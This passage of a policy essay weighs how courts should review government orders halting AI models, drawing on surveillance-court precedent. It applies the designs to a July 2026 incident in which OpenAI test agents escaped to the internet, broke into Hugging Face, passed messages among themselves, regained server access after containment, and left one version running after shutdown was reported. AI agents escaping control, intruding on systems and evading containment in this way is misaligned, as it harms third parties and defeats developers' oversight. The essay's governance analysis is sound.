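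The law would also need to bar a second order based on the same facts, as the FRONTIER Act does for its provisional orders. Otherwise a secretary could sign a new seven-day order every week, much as the SEC did with its 37 trading suspensions.

### What the government should have to prove

A judge who only had to check that the order was not arbitrary would confirm almost any order that came with a few pages of reasons. The *Winter* test requires irreparable harm to be likely, so under it she would have to let a model be turned back on even if the chance of disaster was one in twenty.

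The surveillance law avoids this problem because the judge decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the target is currently a foreign agent, rather than estimating how likely an attack is. An AI law could likewise require probable cause to believe that a model has escaped its developer's control, or has broken into a computer system that nobody told it to access. The logs might provide that evidence within a few days, and nobody would have to forecast $1 billion of damage. But this standard wouldn't cover a model that hasn't done anything yet, such as one that has just shown in a test that it can design a pathogen. A published danger threshold would suit that case better.

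The standard could also rise with time. Probable cause might be enough for the first month, after which the government would have to show that the danger was likely. Congress would have to write this into the statute.

The statute should also require the judge to decide the facts independently. A commentary in The Dispatch notes that courts have mostly refused to let presidents define words such as "invasion", but have often been "overly deferential" about whether the facts fit the definition. An essay in Lawfare similarly argues that judges may need to examine claimed emergencies more closely. The case for halting an AI system would depend mainly on facts, which judges have been weakest at reviewing.

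### Who should be in the room

The surveillance court hears only the government, because a spy who learned of the application would stop using his phone. The weakness of this arrangement became clear in the case of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Four judges in turn approved surveillance of him in 2016 and 2017. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications, which nobody in the courtroom had been able to point out. In 2024 Congress required that, where practicable, the judge who issued an order against an American also decide whether to extend it.

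A developer already knows that its model is off, so there is no reason to keep the developer out of the hearing. Some of the evidence may describe a working method of attack. The judge could close that part of the hearing to the public, but the developer's lawyers would still need to see the evidence, with security clearances if necessary. A drafter could copy the FRONTIER Act's rule that the developer gets to see whatever the secretary relied on.

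The surveillance law is also a model for keeping a judge available. Under the U.S. Code's *Designation of judges*, the Chief Justice chooses 11 district judges from at least seven judicial circuits, and at least three of them must live within 20 miles of the District of Columbia. The judges take turns on duty, so an official with an emergency knows whom to call.

Eleven judges would be too many for AI cases. If halts were as rare as EPA's uses of section 303, about one every three years, each judge would hear a case roughly every 33 years. A panel of three would probably do better if the judges took part in a practice emergency every few months, with the same technical advisers they would use in a real one. Whoever picks the judges would have more influence over the results with a smaller panel, but choosing them by lot from volunteers would reduce that risk.

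### Would judges simply approve?

The surveillance court's record looks bad, since it rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012. If judges confirmed AI halts at that rate, the deadline would be a formality, and one official's decision would in practice be enough to halt a developer's model.

The rejection rate makes the court look more passive than it was. In 2013 its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators that over three months about 24% of applications had changed substantially because of the court's questions. Officials also withdrew weak applications or never filed them. The court sometimes imposed limits the government disliked, though not always successfully. The Congressional Research Service recounts that in 2002 the court approved surveillance only with restrictions, and a higher court reversed the decision.

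Judges deciding whether to confirm an agency order would also hear from a developer with good lawyers and engineers who know the model. In the DEBT Box case, Judge Shelby kept renewing an unopposed freeze, then ended it within weeks after someone objected. This is a reason to expect judges to refuse more orders than the surveillance court has.

But a judge would find it harder to refuse to confirm a halt than to refuse to order one. Refusing to order a halt leaves the model running, while refusing to confirm one allows it to be switched back on after a cabinet secretary has called it a threat to many lives. Few judges would want to do that, even if the government's evidence was thin and the law counted that against it. Some orders that no judge would have issued on the first night would therefore still be in force after a week, though it is impossible to say how many.

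### Would a week offline already decide the matter?

Suppose a developer launches a model and the secretary halts it the next day. A week later, a judge refuses to confirm the order, but the launch has already failed because journalists have moved on and some customers have signed contracts with a rival.

This objection is strong, and a deadline can only reduce the problem. The secretary could still threaten a company by telephone, though in the invented example the threatened loss would be $140 million, compared with $900 million under the FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit. A large developer might defy that threat, but a smaller one about to run out of money probably would not.

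The harm from a halt depends heavily on whether anyone is paying to use the model. Halting a model used only inside the developer's laboratory delays research and may set the developer back against its competitors, but it doesn't lose the developer any customers. Congress could give the government seven days to get a court to confirm a halt on an internal model, and only two days for a model on sale. A narrow order, of the kind the FRONTIER Act allows, would also let the developer keep most of the revenue.

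### July 2026 under three designs

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case for comparing the designs. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The report covers OpenAI's own failure, but outside security experts validated its key findings.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. OpenAI staff trace the activity to a test of hacking ability and let the test continue |
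| 5 July | OpenAI finds that someone has administrator-level control of an internal server that supplies software to its agents, and takes the server offline |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet through a different flaw in the same kind of server |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible, tells Hugging Face and begins to contain them |
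| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23 July | OpenAI staff report that all work on the main model's family has stopped |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more version from the same family still running and shuts it down |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. Hugging Face had already told law enforcement, so officials could have known by 16 July that an AI system had attacked a company. But The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were. Officials therefore could not have halted the system, because the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires an emergency order to identify the developer and the model, and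 a judge would have needed a defendant too.

The comparison assumes that Congress had passed a law whose trigger covered this incident. The 50-casualty and $1 billion thresholds probably would not have covered it. The comparison also assumes that OpenAI told Commerce on 20 July and that officials spent the same few hours preparing their papers under each design.

| | Court-first | Agency-first, on the FRONTIER Act's calendar | Confirm-or-lapse, seven days |
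|---|---|---|---|
| Days from the start of the attack until anyone knew which model to halt | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Days the procedure adds | Up to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Halt takes effect | 21 or 22 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| When a judge rules on the danger | 21 or 22 July | Only if OpenAI sues over a final order, which could come as late as 3 September | By 27 July |
| Who has to go to court | The government | OpenAI | The government |

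No design could have helped for nine days, and after that the choice of design changes the date of the halt by at most two days. If OpenAI had first told an outside expert, who then took the full 72 hours to alert Commerce, that step alone would have added more delay than the judge. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August to report.

By 20 July the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week. Hugging Face had itself stopped the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. But on 19 July agents using another unreleased OpenAI model had regained administrator access to the company's software server and taken control of a cluster of its machines. OpenAI then took three to nine days to shut everything down, and a binding order might have shortened that.

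A confirm-or-lapse rule would have brought OpenAI and the government before a judge by 27 July. OpenAI would have told the judge, in good faith, that every version of the model was off. The judge might well have let the order lapse, two days before the company found the version still running. A judge in that position should ask how the developer knows its list of running copies is complete.

The July case also suits a narrow order. The main model in the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so halting it would not have affected customers. The attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were using. OpenAI later measured that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software the company uses in ChatGPT. If that measurement is right, an order could have banned tests without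 those protections while letting ordinary users keep using the model. Officials would have had to rely on the company's claim on the first night, but they could have checked it before the hearing.

The nine days were lost because the evidence was split between two companies. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. The companies compared evidence on 20 July and found they were looking at the same stolen credentials. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's server. An office that received reports from both victims and developers might have made the connection sooner.

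An agency would have had more information to act on if developers also had to report what went wrong inside their own tests. Had OpenAI reported the compromised server on 5 July, officials could have acted under any of the three designs before the agents reached the internet on 8 July, even if a judge had taken two days. They probably would not have, because OpenAI's own leaders didn't grasp at the time that the agents had been passing messages to each other, and a short incident report would have shown officials only a broken server that the company had already repaired.

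A seven-day order signed on 5 July would have expired on 12 July, the second day of the real attack. OpenAI stopped its tests for two days and fixed the flaw it knew about, but the agents found another the day after the tests resumed. A longer halt would have helped only if someone had used the week to look for the second flaw.
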